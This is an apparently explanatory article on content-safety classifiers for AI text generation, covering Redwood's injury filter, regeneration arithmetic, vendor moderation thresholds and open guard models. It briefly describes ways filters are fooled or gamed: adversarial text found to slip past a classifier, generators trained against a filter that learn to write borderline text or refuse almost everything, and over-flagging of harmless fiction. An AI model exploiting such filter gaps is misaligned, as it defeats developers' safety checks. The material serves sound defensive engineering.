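Redwood wanted the strictest filter that would not noticeably reduce the quality of the text. Contractors compared pairs of unfiltered continuations of the same excerpt and picked the better one or declared a tie, which counted as half a win. The researchers could then simulate any threshold without collecting new judgments by discarding the continuations that scored above it and calculating the win rate of the rest. A win rate of 50% meant no loss of quality. Redwood chose the lowest threshold at which the 95% confidence interval for the win rate stayed above 48%.

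Redwood trained four versions of the classifier, with thresholds from 0.17% to 0.21%, so a sentence failed if the classifier gave it more than about a 1 in 500 chance of adding an injury. At these thresholds, each version missed only 2 or 3 of the 2,447 injuries. When raters compared filtered and unfiltered sentences for 5,000 excerpts, they preferred the filtered ones 49.2% to 49.6% of the time, with a margin of error of about 0.7 points.

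The share of continuations containing an injury fell from 2.4% to about 0.003%, or roughly one sentence in 33,000. This estimate is based on two or three missed injuries, so the true rate could easily be three times as high. Measuring it more precisely would be expensive. Redwood estimates that to find a single failure, labellers would have to read about 30,000 random sentences, at a cost of about $10,000.

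The tradeoff was a false positive rate of about 25%. Only about 9% of the sentences the classifier rejected contained an injury. One harmless sentence it rejected described a large red button on the back of a truck. But the system drew another sentence after each rejection, and readers barely noticed.

Regeneration reduces quality so little because it doesn't change the generator's style. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026), which presents a method for filtering text in small steps as a model writes it, notes that the first accepted draft is an exact sample from the model's own distribution of continuations with the failing ones removed. Fiction also leaves many continuations to choose from. In the AXRP podcast interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, Ziegler, the experiment's lead researcher, expects that such a strict filter would do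 more damage to a task with fewer good answers, such as writing a story that has to reach a particular outcome.

The average is also a poor measure of quality in the scenes where a filter matters most. A score of 49.4% could result from a tiny loss in every excerpt, or from filtered text that lost every comparison for 1.2% of excerpts and was as good as the original for the rest. Most fan fiction excerpts are not fight scenes, so a filter could ruin the fight scenes and still score close to 50%. Raters also judged only one sentence at a time. Ziegler calls this "easy mode" compared with generating a whole story, and expects that a story filtered sentence by sentence would eventually become boring.

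### The arithmetic of trying again

The injury rate of 0.003% is an average too, and a short calculation shows how much it can vary between scenes. Take one story excerpt, and suppose that a share *h* of the drafts the generator might write for it are harmful. The classifier misses a share *m* of harmful drafts and wrongly flags a share *f* of harmless ones. It accepts a draft with probability

a = hm + (1 − h)(1 − f).

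The harmful share of accepted text is hm / a, and the system generates 1 / a drafts on average to get one that passes. The table shows the results for a classifier that misses 10% of harmful text and flags 5% of harmless text.

| Harmful share of drafts | Share of drafts accepted | Harmful share of accepted text | Average drafts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 94.2% | 0.1% | 1.1 |
| 10% | 86.5% | 1.2% | 1.2 |
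| 50% | 52.5% | 9.5% | 1.9 |
| 90% | 18.5% | 49% | 5.4 |
| 99% | 10.9% | 91% | 9.2 |

The classifier is equally accurate in every row, so filtering always multiplies the odds that text is harmful by the same factor, m / (1 − f), which is about 0.105 here. In a calm scene, odds of 1 to 99 fall to about 1 to 940. In a battle where nine drafts in ten are harmful, odds of 9 to 1 fall only to about even. Regeneration is therefore least effective and slowest in scenes where drafts are most often harmful.

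More attempts do not improve the text that passes. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives a similar formula for mathematical solutions that a model generates and a checker accepts or rejects. In that formula, the share of accepted solutions that are wrong depends on how often the model is right and how often the checker errs, not on the number of attempts.

But the number of attempts does affect how often the user sees harmful text at all, so capping it can improve safety as well as save money. In the battle example, an application that gives up after one failed draft shows harmful text 9% of the time, harmless text 9.5% of the time and nothing otherwise. It shows harmful text 31% of the time if it allows five drafts, 42% if it allows ten and 49% if there is no limit. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) proves more generally that a system allowed only a few attempts does almost as well as it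 would with a perfect checker, but that its performance reaches a ceiling when it is allowed many.

Repeated rejections are also evidence that the scene itself tends to produce harmful text. Suppose 95% of scenes are calm and 5% are battles, and that 1% of drafts for calm scenes and 90% of drafts for battles are harmful. After two rejections in a row, the chance that the scene is a battle rises from 5% to 91%. Redwood's researchers suggested early in the project that a filter could become stricter with each draft it rejects, because a draft that passes after 99 failures is unusually likely to be harmful text that the filter missed.

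Failures were concentrated in the difficult excerpts. Redwood's classifiers rejected about 25% of random sentences but 50–60% of the drafts the system produced while regenerating, because difficult excerpts use up far more drafts. For example, if the classifier rejected 18% of drafts for nine excerpts in ten and 90% for the tenth, it would reject 25% of random sentences but 52% of all drafts. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) likewise divides tasks into easy and hard ones, with a different rejection rate for each.

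For the same reason, the miss rate on random sentences does not directly give the failure rate of the whole system. As Ziegler explains in the interview, a difficult excerpt might need 20 drafts, and each harmful draft is another chance for the classifier to make a mistake. Redwood's estimate of 0.003% gives such excerpts more weight.

Redwood's strict threshold made the multiplier in the odds calculation much smaller, about 0.0011. If the classifier were as accurate as it is on average in a scene where 90% of drafts add an injury, about 1% of accepted sentences would still contain one, more than 300 times the average rate. The system would need about 13 drafts per accepted sentence. A classifier is probably less accurate in such scenes, since the harmless drafts will mention weapons and blood too.

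### When every draft fails

Depending on the version of the classifier, between 3 and 13 of the 5,000 excerpts had no draft that passed in 100 attempts. Some of these excerpts are hard to continue without someone getting hurt. In one, a minotaur charges at a narrator whose back is against a tree, and the excerpt ends with "The minotaur charged too fast." Others are not violent. One is a recipe for a potion made with daisy roots and ginger, and another explains what determines eye colour. It is unlikely that all 100 continuations of the recipe described someone getting hurt, so the classifier probably rejected them because of the excerpt rather than the new sentence.

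*HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) documents this fault in a modern guard model. Its developers collected 332 pairs of responses. Both responses in a pair answered the same prompt, but one turned harmful partway through and the other stayed safe. Before corrective training, the guard flagged only the harmful response in just 13.9% of pairs, and it never flagged only the safe one. Errors in classifying the responses would sometimes have produced that result. The developers concluded that the guard's classifications were based on the prompt.

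If the prompt causes the classifier to flag a response wrongly, generating another response cannot clear the flag. The arithmetic above assumes that the classifier's errors on each draft are independent, so it is too optimistic for a classifier with this problem. A developer can look for the problem by reading cases in which several drafts for one prompt all failed.

An application also needs a plan for when it runs out of attempts. Redwood's system returned nothing, and the researchers counted that as a loss in the quality comparison. The method in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* uses the failed candidate with the best safety score. Using failed text may be acceptable when a scene is slightly gorier than the player's setting allows, but not for content that the application must never show.

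### Redwood's later verdict

Redwood later wrote that the tone of its first announcement had been "too positive". It had hoped to build a filter with no failures that anyone could find, but it still found some by sampling at random. Training the classifier on text written to fool it made it harder to fool, but it was still far from secure.

A filter that rarely fails can still miss obvious injuries. After publishing the paper, one of the researchers went looking for a glaring failure and found one in about 40 minutes. The text included the words "His eyes exploded, and he died instantly", but the classifier gave it only a 0.10% chance of containing an injury, low enough to pass. A threshold of 0.1% would have caught it, but Redwood had already chosen the strictest thresholds that met its standard for story quality.

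Ziegler also told AXRP that the definition of injury was too broad. The labellers counted many ambiguous cases as injuries, which was reasonable for training but meant that the test measured borderline judgments along with serious failures. He would now define the real failure narrowly and train the classifier to reject a wider range of text around it, leaving a margin for error. For example, the developers of a game that must never describe torture could train its filter to reject any serious injury to a prisoner, but count only the torture scenes that got through as failures.

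### Longer text and stronger models

Redwood's system wrote one sentence at a time, while a current model can write a chapter in one response. Suppose each sentence has an independent 2% chance of failing. A 100-sentence chapter would pass only 13% of the time, and an application that regenerated the entire chapter after each failure would generate about 750 sentences on average to get a chapter that passed. Regenerating only the failed sentences would take about 102.

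*SentGuard* (2026) describes a guard model that checks responses sentence by sentence and catches 90.5% of unsafe cases within two sentences, with a false positive rate of 7.41%. But in a story, regenerating only the latest sentence may not be enough. Once the minotaur is charging, the sentence that put the narrator in danger has already passed the filter, and he gets hurt in nearly every natural continuation.

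The application can hold back more text and rewrite from an earlier point. *CARE* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a 7-billion-parameter model, using questions designed to test safety. The system hides the most recent 40 tokens (about 30 words) from the user while a guard model checks them. If the guard model flags the text, the system deletes the hidden tokens and rewrites them, up to five times.

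Simply generating again reduced harmful responses only from 12.28% to 10.06%, whereas Redwood had cut injuries by a factor of about 800. The kind of text probably explains much of the gap. A random story excerpt rarely leads to an injury, but a model that has begun to answer a harmful question is likely to continue answering it after going back 30 words. Part of the remaining 10.06% may also be disagreement between classifiers, because the researchers used one model to filter the text and another to count the harmful responses.

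The harmful share fell to 4.53% when the system had the model criticise its own text before continuing. The criticism began with words such as "oh I'm sorry, I just realized". This lowers *h*, the share of drafts that are harmful, instead of relying on the classifier to catch them. Response quality fell slightly, with a judge model preferring the answer to one from GPT-4o 56.0% of the time, down from 58.3%.

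With this method, too, extra attempts soon stopped helping. When the researchers hid only 20 tokens and allowed up to 28 attempts, the harmful share levelled off at around 4.5%. When they allowed a single attempt but hid more text, the share fell to about 1%, but users had to wait for about 120 tokens in total. Quality declined gradually as the system intervened more. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes the same procedure with a newer guard model and finds that safety and quality improved over the baseline.

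An apology in the middle of a swordfight would spoil the scene as much as a refusal would. A story application could instead give the generator a hidden instruction, for instance that the pirate captain must survive, and then generate again. Current models follow such instructions far better than Redwood's generator could have, so this should reduce the share of harmful drafts even in battle scenes. Without an instruction, regeneration may be harder with a stronger model, because it follows the plot more closely and so more of its drafts may end in the injury that the scene has been building towards.

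Checking drafts also takes less computation than it did. Redwood had proposed building the classifier into the generator, so that one model could do both jobs with almost no extra computation. *SafeSpec* (2026) does something similar with a safety component of 10 to 30 million parameters, compared with 600 million for the separate guard model in its tests. When text fails, the system guides the generator towards a safe version instead of refusing. The classifier in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* also reads the generator's internal state, but it predicts whether the finished text will be safe, so in principle it could reject the sentence that leads the narrator into the minotaur's path.

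### Training the generator against the filter

Redwood originally planned a second stage that would use the classifier's scores to train the generator itself to avoid describing injuries. It dropped the plan after deciding that the main benefit would be generating fewer drafts that get rejected.

*Don't Walk the Line* (Ball and Haupt, 2025) argues that rewarding a generator for text that passes often produces text that only just passes. The classifier is least reliable near the threshold, so the application ends up with more false positives and false negatives. A story generator trained this way might learn to hint at a stabbing instead of leaving it out.

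They propose rewarding distance from the threshold in either direction. If *t* is the classifier's score, *u* measures how useful the response is, and the threshold is 0.5, the reward is

R = u + |t − 0.5|.

As a text's score rises, showing it becomes a worse choice and blocking it a better one. If the threshold is in the right place, the two choices are equally good there. The system does worst on text that scores exactly at the threshold, because it can show clearly safe text to the user and reliably block clearly harmful text.

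Ball and Haupt trained four models with this reward, using an 8-billion-parameter guard model. For the 7-billion-parameter generator, the average harmfulness of the text that reached the user fell from 0.19 to 0.04, as judged by another language model, while helpfulness hardly changed. The training responses were at most 96 tokens long, so the result may not hold for text as long as a chapter.

When the researchers left out *u* and rewarded only distance from the threshold, their smallest model learned to refuse almost everything, because a refusal is clearly safe. Its helpfulness score on harmless requests fell from 3.14 to 1.24. Training the 7-billion-parameter generator with smaller, weaker classifiers also made it much less helpful.

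The reward also encourages harmful text that is obvious enough for the filter to catch. A generator trained this way could be more dangerous if a developer later removed or replaced the filter. Ball and Haupt leave open what happens when the classifier changes.

This problem would be severe with a threshold as strict as Redwood's 0.002. A perfectly safe sentence is only 0.002 away from that threshold, while an obviously injurious one can be 0.998 away, so the distance term would reward the generator far more for writing injuries. A developer would have to scale the reward separately on each side of the threshold, or stop rewarding distance on the harmful side.

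## Scoring services from OpenAI, Google and Microsoft

Redwood trained its own classifier and could set any threshold. Most developers use a classifier that another company trained, and they can change only what that company allows. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft each offer one, but their scores are of different kinds, so a threshold chosen for one service can't be carried over to another.

### What a developer gets back

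OpenAI's moderation endpoint (an address to which a program sends text for scoring) is free and accepts any text. It covers 13 categories, including harassment, hate, self-harm, sexual content, violence and advice on breaking the law. Some categories have a narrower version for worse cases, such as "violence/graphic" for death and injury in graphic detail. The endpoint returns a score for each category, which is the classifier's confidence that the text belongs in it, but does not block any text.

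A developer can also ask OpenAI to score both the prompt and the response in the same request that generates the text. If the request asks for several responses, each can get its own scores, which suits an application that shows the first response to pass. However, the model still runs even if the prompt scores badly. In the developer forum thread *New feature*, one participant complains that the option "doesn't protect you from OpenAI", apparently because a user's harmful prompt still reaches OpenAI's model under the developer's account. To stop such prompts, a developer has to score them in a separate request first.

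Google builds its filter into the Gemini API, which applications use to access its Gemini models, so the filter checks only Gemini's input and output. Google's *Safety settings* lists four categories of harmful content: harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content and dangerous content. A fifth covers prompts written to get past the filters. For each category, the developer can turn the filter off or choose the probability of harm at which it blocks text: high only, medium and above, or low and above. When text fails, the request ends in an error and the application never receives the text, so it can try again or show a message but can't remove the offending sentence or overrule the filter.

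Azure AI Content Safety, one of two forms of scoring that Microsoft offers, accepts any text and returns a severity for each of four categories: hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. The severity scale runs from 0 to 7 (Microsoft's *Harm categories*), but by default the service returns only 0, 2, 4 and 6 (Microsoft's *Text Operations*).

Microsoft also builds a filter into the language models it hosts for customers, which does block text. It uses the same four categories but calls its levels safe, low, medium and high. Each name seems to cover two steps of the longer scale, judging by example sentences that Microsoft uses for both. Advice on shooting a stranger in another city, for instance, is level 5 on the longer scale and medium on the shorter one.

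| | OpenAI | Google (Gemini API) | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text it scores | Any | Gemini's prompts and responses | Any, or the prompts and responses of hosted models |
| Categories of harmful content | 13 | 4 | 4 |
| What the score measures | Confidence, from 0 to 1 | Probability, in four levels | Severity, from 0 to 7 or in four levels |
| Default | Flags text but blocks nothing | Off for Gemini 2.5 and later | Built-in filter blocks medium and high |
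| What the developer can't switch off | No blocking to switch off | Child safety filter | All four built-in filters, without approval |

### What a developer can't change

OpenAI sets the score threshold for flagging text, but the response does not include it, according to a participant in the forum thread *Understanding category_scores moderation values*. OpenAI prefers false positives to misses. *Why are Playground outputs misclassified as unsafe?*, a help page for its site for trying out models, says "It's better to catch too much". A developer who disagrees can ignore the flag and apply a separate threshold to each score.

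Software that sits between the application and OpenAI can take away that freedom. Mozilla.ai's tool, described in *OpenAI Moderation*, rejects text if OpenAI flags it or if any score exceeds a limit, which is 0.5 by default. If OpenAI flags a swordfight scene, the tool therefore rejects it even when the limit is raised to 0.9.

Google always blocks content that endangers children. On Google Cloud, its platform for businesses, a second fixed filter blocks sensitive personal information. Google Cloud developers who leave the adjustable filters off receive no scores. Google's *Safety and content filters* describes a setting that returns scores without blocking anything, but not every customer can use it. Some developers therefore can't follow AWS's recommendation to record what a filter detects before letting it act.

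Microsoft is the strictest of the three. Every customer can move the built-in filter's threshold between low, medium and high, but needs Microsoft's approval to turn the filter partly or fully off. Only "managed customers" may apply for full control, and Microsoft isn't accepting new ones. Other horror writers can at most set the filter to block only the high level. The labels can also mislead, because Microsoft describes the low threshold as the "least restrictive setting" even though it blocks the most text.

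Microsoft's filter is more flexible in other ways. According to Microsoft, an application can choose a different filter configuration for each request, so a story game could apply one threshold for children and another for adults. Microsoft's *What is Azure AI Content Safety?* also lists a preview feature for creating and training new categories. A game that allows battles but not torture could try to train a category for torture instead of blocking violence in general.

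### Complaints about interrupted roleplay

Users of Google's developer forum complained in 2026 that Google's filters were interrupting fiction. In *Safety filters overly aggressive and truncating outputs for text-based RP*, a developer of roleplaying games reports that the model often cuts off or blocks stories with "slightly mature, edgy, or explicit themes". The developer was using Antigravity, a Google programming tool, and could not find threshold settings like those in the API. They had not met such strict filtering in an earlier tool, the Gemini CLI.

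Another user asked Gemini to play Skippy the Magnificent, a sarcastic character from a series of science fiction novels. According to *False Positive Trigger / Context-Blindness in Safety Layer*, the filter treated Skippy's insults, such as "hairless ape" and "monkey", as harassment or hate speech, and the session ended in a refusal. Someone replied that false triggers were "a very common problem right now".

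These are two individual reports, and neither includes a count of how often harmless text failed. It isn't certain that a filter caused the interruptions. The API's filter returns an error rather than a refusal, so Skippy's refusal may have come from Gemini's own training, like the refusals that AI Dungeon players can mistake for the game's filter. A response can also stop early because it reached its maximum length. Developers on Google Cloud can check why a response ended, because each one includes a code for the reason, with different codes for harmful content, prohibited content and the length limit.

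### Probability and severity

A probability score estimates how likely text is to be harmful or to belong in a harmful category. A severity score estimates how bad the harm would be. Google illustrates the difference with two sentences, "The robot punched me" and "The robot slashed me up". The first might have a higher probability of being unsafe, but a reader might consider the second more severe.

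Suppose a fantasy novel contains an insult, "You are a stupid, worthless coward", and later a graphic description of a soldier's death. The insult is a clear match for harassment, but it is mild. The death is much more gruesome, but Google has no category for violence, so its filter would have to decide whether the scene counts as harassment or dangerous content, and it might well find that unlikely. The two passages could then get these ratings, which are invented for illustration:

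| Passage | Probability | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Insult | High | Low |
| Graphic killing | Low | High |

A filter that blocks text of medium probability or higher would block the insult and allow the killing, while one that blocks text of medium severity or higher would do the reverse. A novelist would probably want to keep both passages and the developer of a children's app to block both, so neither kind of score works for either of them on these two passages.

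Google Cloud can use both scores, blocking text if either one reaches the threshold. In the example, this would block both passages, even at the setting that blocks only high ratings. Google's guide says this combined method is the default, but its older reference page, *SafetySetting*, says the default is probability alone, so developers should set the method explicitly.

Google's strictest setting can be sensitive enough to block insults that aren't aimed at a person. In Google's sample code, the prompt tells Gemini to be as mean as possible and list five disrespectful things to say to the universe after stubbing a toe in the dark. In the sample result, the filter blocks the response as harassment, with a probability of 0.72 and a severity of 0.31, both of which Google rates as medium. In two other samples, Google rates a severity of 0.22 as medium for harassment but 0.28 as low for hate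 speech. The score that counts as medium therefore seems to vary by category or by model.

OpenAI's violence category covers any depiction of death or injury, so a story with a bruise and one with a massacre could both score close to 1. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 would let through text that the classifier is unsure about, not text that is mild. A developer who wants to allow fights without gore would do better to ignore that score and set a threshold for "violence/graphic", which is a rough measure of severity.

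Microsoft defines severity by the consequences of showing the text, and its definitions make some allowance for fiction. "Oedipus stabbed his eyes in despair" is only level 2 for self-harm. The built-in filter rates violent or graphic scenes in fiction as low if they do not glorify or endorse violence, while it rates threats as medium. The caller's threat in the thriller, "tonight I am going to kill you", should therefore be rated low if the classifier identifies it as part of a story and medium if it does not. The default threshold lies between these ratings, so the line reaches the reader only in the first case. The severity score doesn't indicate the classifier's confidence, which is also a weakness of Hive's scores.

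### A list of animals that just failed

Before the moderation endpoint, OpenAI offered a content filter that worked much like the guard models described earlier. A language model classified the text as 0, 1 or 2, with 2 meaning unsafe. Because the model's confidence was sometimes low, OpenAI told developers to act on a 2 only if its probability was high enough.

The filter expressed this as a log-probability, the natural logarithm of the probability. Log-probabilities are negative, and the closer one is to zero, the more likely the answer. OpenAI's limit was −0.355, a probability of about 70% (e^−0.355).

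In the forum thread *Content filter and logprobs labelling a bunch of animal names*, a developer describes generating a list of animals that began with bee, mouse, duck and chicken. The filter labelled this harmless list 2 with a log-probability of −0.35437, which is a probability of 70.16%. OpenAI's rule set the limit at 70.12%, so the list counted as unsafe by 0.04 of a percentage point. Some of the animals, including pig, cow and cockroach, are also insults, which may have raised the score.

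The first reply in the thread got the rule backwards. It said that only values below −0.355 were unsafe, so the list was "good to go". OpenAI's instruction to "accept this outcome" if the log-probability was greater than −0.355 meant accepting the label 2, but a reader could take it to mean accepting the text. Below the limit, the developer was supposed to use whichever of the labels 0 and 1 was more likely, as OpenAI's sample code did. A later reply corrected the mistake by converting the limit to 70%.

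An application built on the first reply would have shown users the text that the filter rated unsafe with the highest confidence, and rejected the doubtful cases. A developer can catch this kind of error by testing the finished application with one obviously harmful text and one obviously harmless text.

Changing the threshold to −0.354 would have let the list through, but it would not have helped a harmless text at 71%. Some text will always fall just on the wrong side of a threshold, so a single example is a poor reason to change it.

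The sample code also treated any answer other than 0, 1 or 2 as unsafe, so the application would reject the text if the filter malfunctioned. Microsoft's built-in filter instead lets the request through unfiltered if it is down or too slow, and Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* advises developers to look for an error message in the results. OpenAI's current service can return an error in place of scores when it generates and scores text together. In both cases, an application that looks only for high scores would accept unchecked text.

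### Why an old threshold can fail on a new version

A threshold set for one version of a classifier can stop working with the next, even if the new version is better at telling harmful text from harmless text. For example, if the new version gives most fight scenes higher scores, many harmless scenes that used to pass will fail.

Researchers have measured the effect of such a change in Google's Perspective API. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched this free service in 2017 to score online comments for toxicity, and researchers also used it to score the output of language models. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) reports that other researchers used a later version to rescore a well-known set of prompts. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed in the other direction, so the number of toxic prompts fell by 49%. The rescoring also changed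 the ranking of 37 language models in a toxicity benchmark. Jigsaw had retrained the classifier without publishing version numbers or a list of changes.

On text like those prompts, an application that blocked whatever Perspective considered toxic would have blocked about half as much after the update, with no change to its code. The figures do not show which version was more accurate. If the old version had too many false positives, users would have been better off with the new one, but the developer would have had to check to know this.

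OpenAI has changed what its moderation scores mean. It warned in earlier documentation, quoted in the forum thread *Category Scores from Moderation OpenAI API*, that the scores "should not be interpreted as probabilities". In 2024 it released its current moderation model and said in *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* that it had calibrated the scores to reflect the likelihood of a match. A score of 0.5 is now supposed to mean a chance of about one in two, so a developer who kept the same threshold after switching from the older model was applying a different rule.

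Hartmann and colleagues warn that OpenAI's service now carries the same risk as Perspective, because developers usually request "omni-moderation-latest", a name that can refer to a different model at any time. Mozilla.ai's tool also accepts "omni-moderation-2024-09-26", the name of one particular version. In June 2026, OpenAI still presented that version as its moderation model, so the two names probably referred to the same classifier. Requesting the dated version protects a developer from unannounced changes, but only while OpenAI keeps it available.

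Google ties its adjustable filters to the Gemini model that the application uses. It does not update the filter for a model it has already released, but may change it for the next one. This protects developers from silent updates, but upgrading to a better model can also change the filter.

Default settings can change between model versions. According to its older documentation, Google blocked text with a medium or higher probability of harm unless the developer chose otherwise. From Gemini 2.5 onwards, the adjustable filters are off by default. An application that relied on the old default would have lost these filters when it moved to a newer model, even if its developer hadn't changed any safety settings.

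Perspective's last day is December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, and Jigsaw offers no direct help with moving to another service. Jigsaw says it is closing Perspective because AI has advanced and there is less demand for a separate tool of this kind. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text so that researchers can still compare new classifiers with it. Developers can't reuse their Perspective thresholds with another service, because it will give the same text different scores.

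### How to set a threshold and maintain it

One developer on OpenAI's forum, who was checking images, asked whether a sexual content score of 50% meant pornography or "a woman in a short skirt". Developers who score text face the same question and can't answer it from documentation alone. They have to look at what their application produces at each score.

The first step is to collect passages from the application and have people label them according to its own policy. A random sample will contain very little harmful text, so it helps to take passages from every range of scores and then adjust for how common each range is. The low range matters because it contains the harmful passages that the classifier misses. Suppose 990,000 of a million passages score below 0.2, and people read 300 of those and find one harmful passage. The best estimate is that about 3,300 of the 990,000 are harmful,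 but because it rests on a single example, the true number could plausibly be under 100 or as high as 18,000.

The developer then counts false positives and false negatives at several thresholds, separately for each category because accuracy varies between them. OpenAI's own figures, on a scale where 1 is perfect, range from 0.64 for threatening harassment to 0.95 for sexual content. Categories also differ in how much harmless text resembles text that should be flagged. An adventure game produces harmless violence on almost every turn but probably little that resembles hate speech. The developer can then use the error counts in the first section's formula for expected loss to choose a threshold.

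Microsoft advises developers to measure again after they add or change a filter. They should also do so when the vendor updates the classifier. Repeating the measurement takes much less work than the first one because developers can reuse the labels and only have to collect new scores. The table shows invented results for one category, using 600 harmless and 60 harmful passages.

| Classifier and threshold | Harmless passages flagged | Harmful passages missed |
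|---|---|---|
| Old version, 0.70 | 12 | 6 |
| New version, 0.70 | 72 | 3 |
| New version, 0.85 | 9 | 5 |

The new version is better because at 0.85 it makes fewer errors of both kinds. But a developer who left the threshold at 0.70 would see six times as many harmless passages fail and might conclude that the update had made the classifier worse.

Vendors do not always announce updates. A developer can detect one by scoring the same hundred passages every day and checking whether the scores change. This is easy with OpenAI's endpoint or Azure AI Content Safety, which accept any text. It is harder with Gemini's filter, because the developer can submit stored passages only as prompts, and the filter may score prompts differently from responses. The sample also needs new passages when the developer changes the application's text generator or the application attracts a different kind of user,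 because the old passages will no longer resemble the text being classified.

A labelled sample also makes it easier to change vendors. A developer leaving Perspective can score the sample with the new service and look for thresholds that give similar error counts. To compare the two services passage by passage, the developer has to collect Perspective's scores before it closes.

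## Guard models and the tests of their accuracy

A developer can download and run a guard model instead of relying on a vendor's scoring service. The users' text stays on the developer's own servers, and the classifier changes only when the developer replaces it. Because anyone can run these models, researchers can compare them on the same text. In the comparisons published in 2026, the best guard models look nearly perfect on some tests and not much better than a classifier that flags everything on others. The choice of test items explains much of that difference.

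### Models with fixed categories

Most guard models learn a fixed list of harms in training. Meta's Llama Guard 3 started as an ordinary language model with 8 billion parameters. *ExpGuard* (2026), a study of moderation in specialised fields, explains that Meta then trained it on labelled examples to answer "safe" or "unsafe" and to name any categories the text violates. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard has a third answer, "controversial", for text that some applications would allow and others would not. NVIDIA's *llama-3.1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3* describes a guard model that covers 23 categories and works in nine languages.

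The Allen Institute for AI trained WildGuard on about 49,000 prompts and 38,000 pairs of prompts and responses. The model predicts at once whether the request is harmful, whether the response refuses it, and whether the response is harmful. Detecting refusals can prevent a classifier from wrongly flagging them as harmful. In *GLiGuard*, Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026) count a response as safe if their model classifies it as a refusal.

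Category descriptions can be very brief. NVIDIA's template lists "Threat", "Profanity" and "Immoral/Unethical" with no definitions, so the model relies on what it learned from its training labels. A developer can't tell from the list whether a threat in a thriller counts as a "Threat".

A guard model with a fixed list of harm types can also miss harms outside that list. Hu, at the Illinois Institute of Technology, ran four guard models on six test sets. Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of the harmful items and Google's ShieldGemma missed 50.2%. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, while one of the test sets has 14, so some of its misses are harms that Google did not train it to detect.

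Llama Guard and most other guard models write their answers one word at a time. GLiGuard instead reads the text together with the names of the categories and scores all the categories in a single step. It has 0.3 billion parameters and took 26 milliseconds to check a short text, compared with 426 milliseconds for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard. It was nearly as accurate. The speed is useful when an application checks several drafts before showing one.

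### Policies written in plain language

Other guard models read a written policy along with the text. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard and IBM's Granite Guardian work this way. *DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2026) describes another such model, built to judge text by rules that users write. A developer can change what these models flag by editing the policy, without retraining them.

The policy can explicitly exempt fiction. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison made in partnership with NVIDIA, includes the policy that the firm wrote for gpt-oss-safeguard. The policy forbids harmful depictions and requests for help with harm, but allows a "benign mention", which raises a sensitive topic in news, fiction or education "without seeking to enable harm". One example it classes as safe is a request for a steamy romance scene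 between consenting adults. The caller's threat in the thriller should also be classed as safe, because nobody can use it to hurt anyone.

Exemptions need careful wording. Artificial Analysis' instruction for Granite Guardian exempts "fictional" discussion but forbids instructions that enable harm, which leaves it unclear whether a novel is safe if a character explains how to build a working weapon. A story application could resolve this with two sentences: "Threats, injuries and deaths within the story are safe. Instructions that would work outside the story are unsafe, even if a character gives them."

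An exemption for fiction helps only if the guard model can identify the text as fiction. A single line of dialogue may not show that it is fiction, but the developer of a story game can say so in the policy. Artificial Analysis did not run the same model with and without the exemption, so its results do not show how much difference the exemption makes. Its policies also cover only the user's message, so a developer would have to rewrite them to check responses.

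Some guard models write out their reasoning before they give a verdict. Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) found in *ConsisGuard* that the reasoning and the verdict can disagree. A model may identify a harm in its reasoning and still answer "safe", or find the text acceptable and answer "unsafe". A developer who reads the reasoning to find out why a scene failed should check that it supports the verdict.

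### From a word to a score

A guard model's one-word answer doesn't show how close the decision was. Suppose a guard model checks the caller's threat and gives "safe" a probability of 0.63 and "unsafe" 0.27. It will write "safe", but its score, calculated as in the first section, is 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.63) = 0.30, so an application with a threshold of 0.25 would reject the line. For guard models that answer "yes" or "no", Hu makes the same calculation with those two words.

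Qwen3Guard has a third answer, "controversial", so its score depends on whether the application accepts controversial text. If the model gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.2, "controversial" 0.5 and "safe" 0.3, the score is 0.2 if the application accepts such text and 0.7 if it doesn't. Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, measured the effect of this choice on a large test. Counting "controversial" as unsafe gave Qwen3Guard a recall of 84% and a precision of 69%. Counting it as safe lowered recall to 47% and raised precision to 89%.

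Some companies do not reveal these probabilities for their models. A developer can instead ask the model to state its confidence, as Hu did with a scale from 1 to 10. For six general-purpose models that allowed both methods, stated confidence was closer to actual accuracy, but the probabilities were better at picking out the verdicts most likely to be wrong. The probabilities, where available, are therefore the better choice for deciding which items to send to human reviewers.

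### Overconfidence in both directions

Hu's six general-purpose models were 94% confident on average and right 74% of the time, a gap of about 20 percentage points. The guard models' average gap between confidence and accuracy was smaller, at 13 points, on test sets that did not overlap with their known training data.

That average is a poor guide to which mistakes a model makes. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of harmless items and missed only 8% of harmful ones. Its confidence was off by 3 percentage points on harmful items and by 73 on harmless ones, because it almost always rated text unsafe with high confidence. OLMo-2-7B made the opposite mistakes, flagging 10% of harmless items and missing 54% of harmful ones, but it still had one of the smallest overall gaps between confidence and accuracy.

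Two of Hu's test items show the difference. Llama-3.1-8B flagged a sentence that calls coming out to one's parents "the most freeing thing i have ever done". OLMo-2-7B passed a statement that disabled children should not be allowed in public schools, perhaps because it contains no slur. If these models were used to screen a novel, Llama-3.1-8B would flag gay characters talking about their lives, and OLMo-2-7B would miss politely worded bigotry.

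These are small models from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones are more balanced. OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini flagged 10% of harmless items and missed 19% of harmful ones. The format of the question also affects the results. Hu asked four of the models to choose between option A, "flag", and option B, "do not flag". Swapping the letters reversed a model's tendency in 4 of 12 comparisons, all involving Gemma-2-9B or OLMo-2-7B. A developer who uses a general-purpose model as a classifier should try both orders before trusting its error rates.

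### Clear cases and borderline cases

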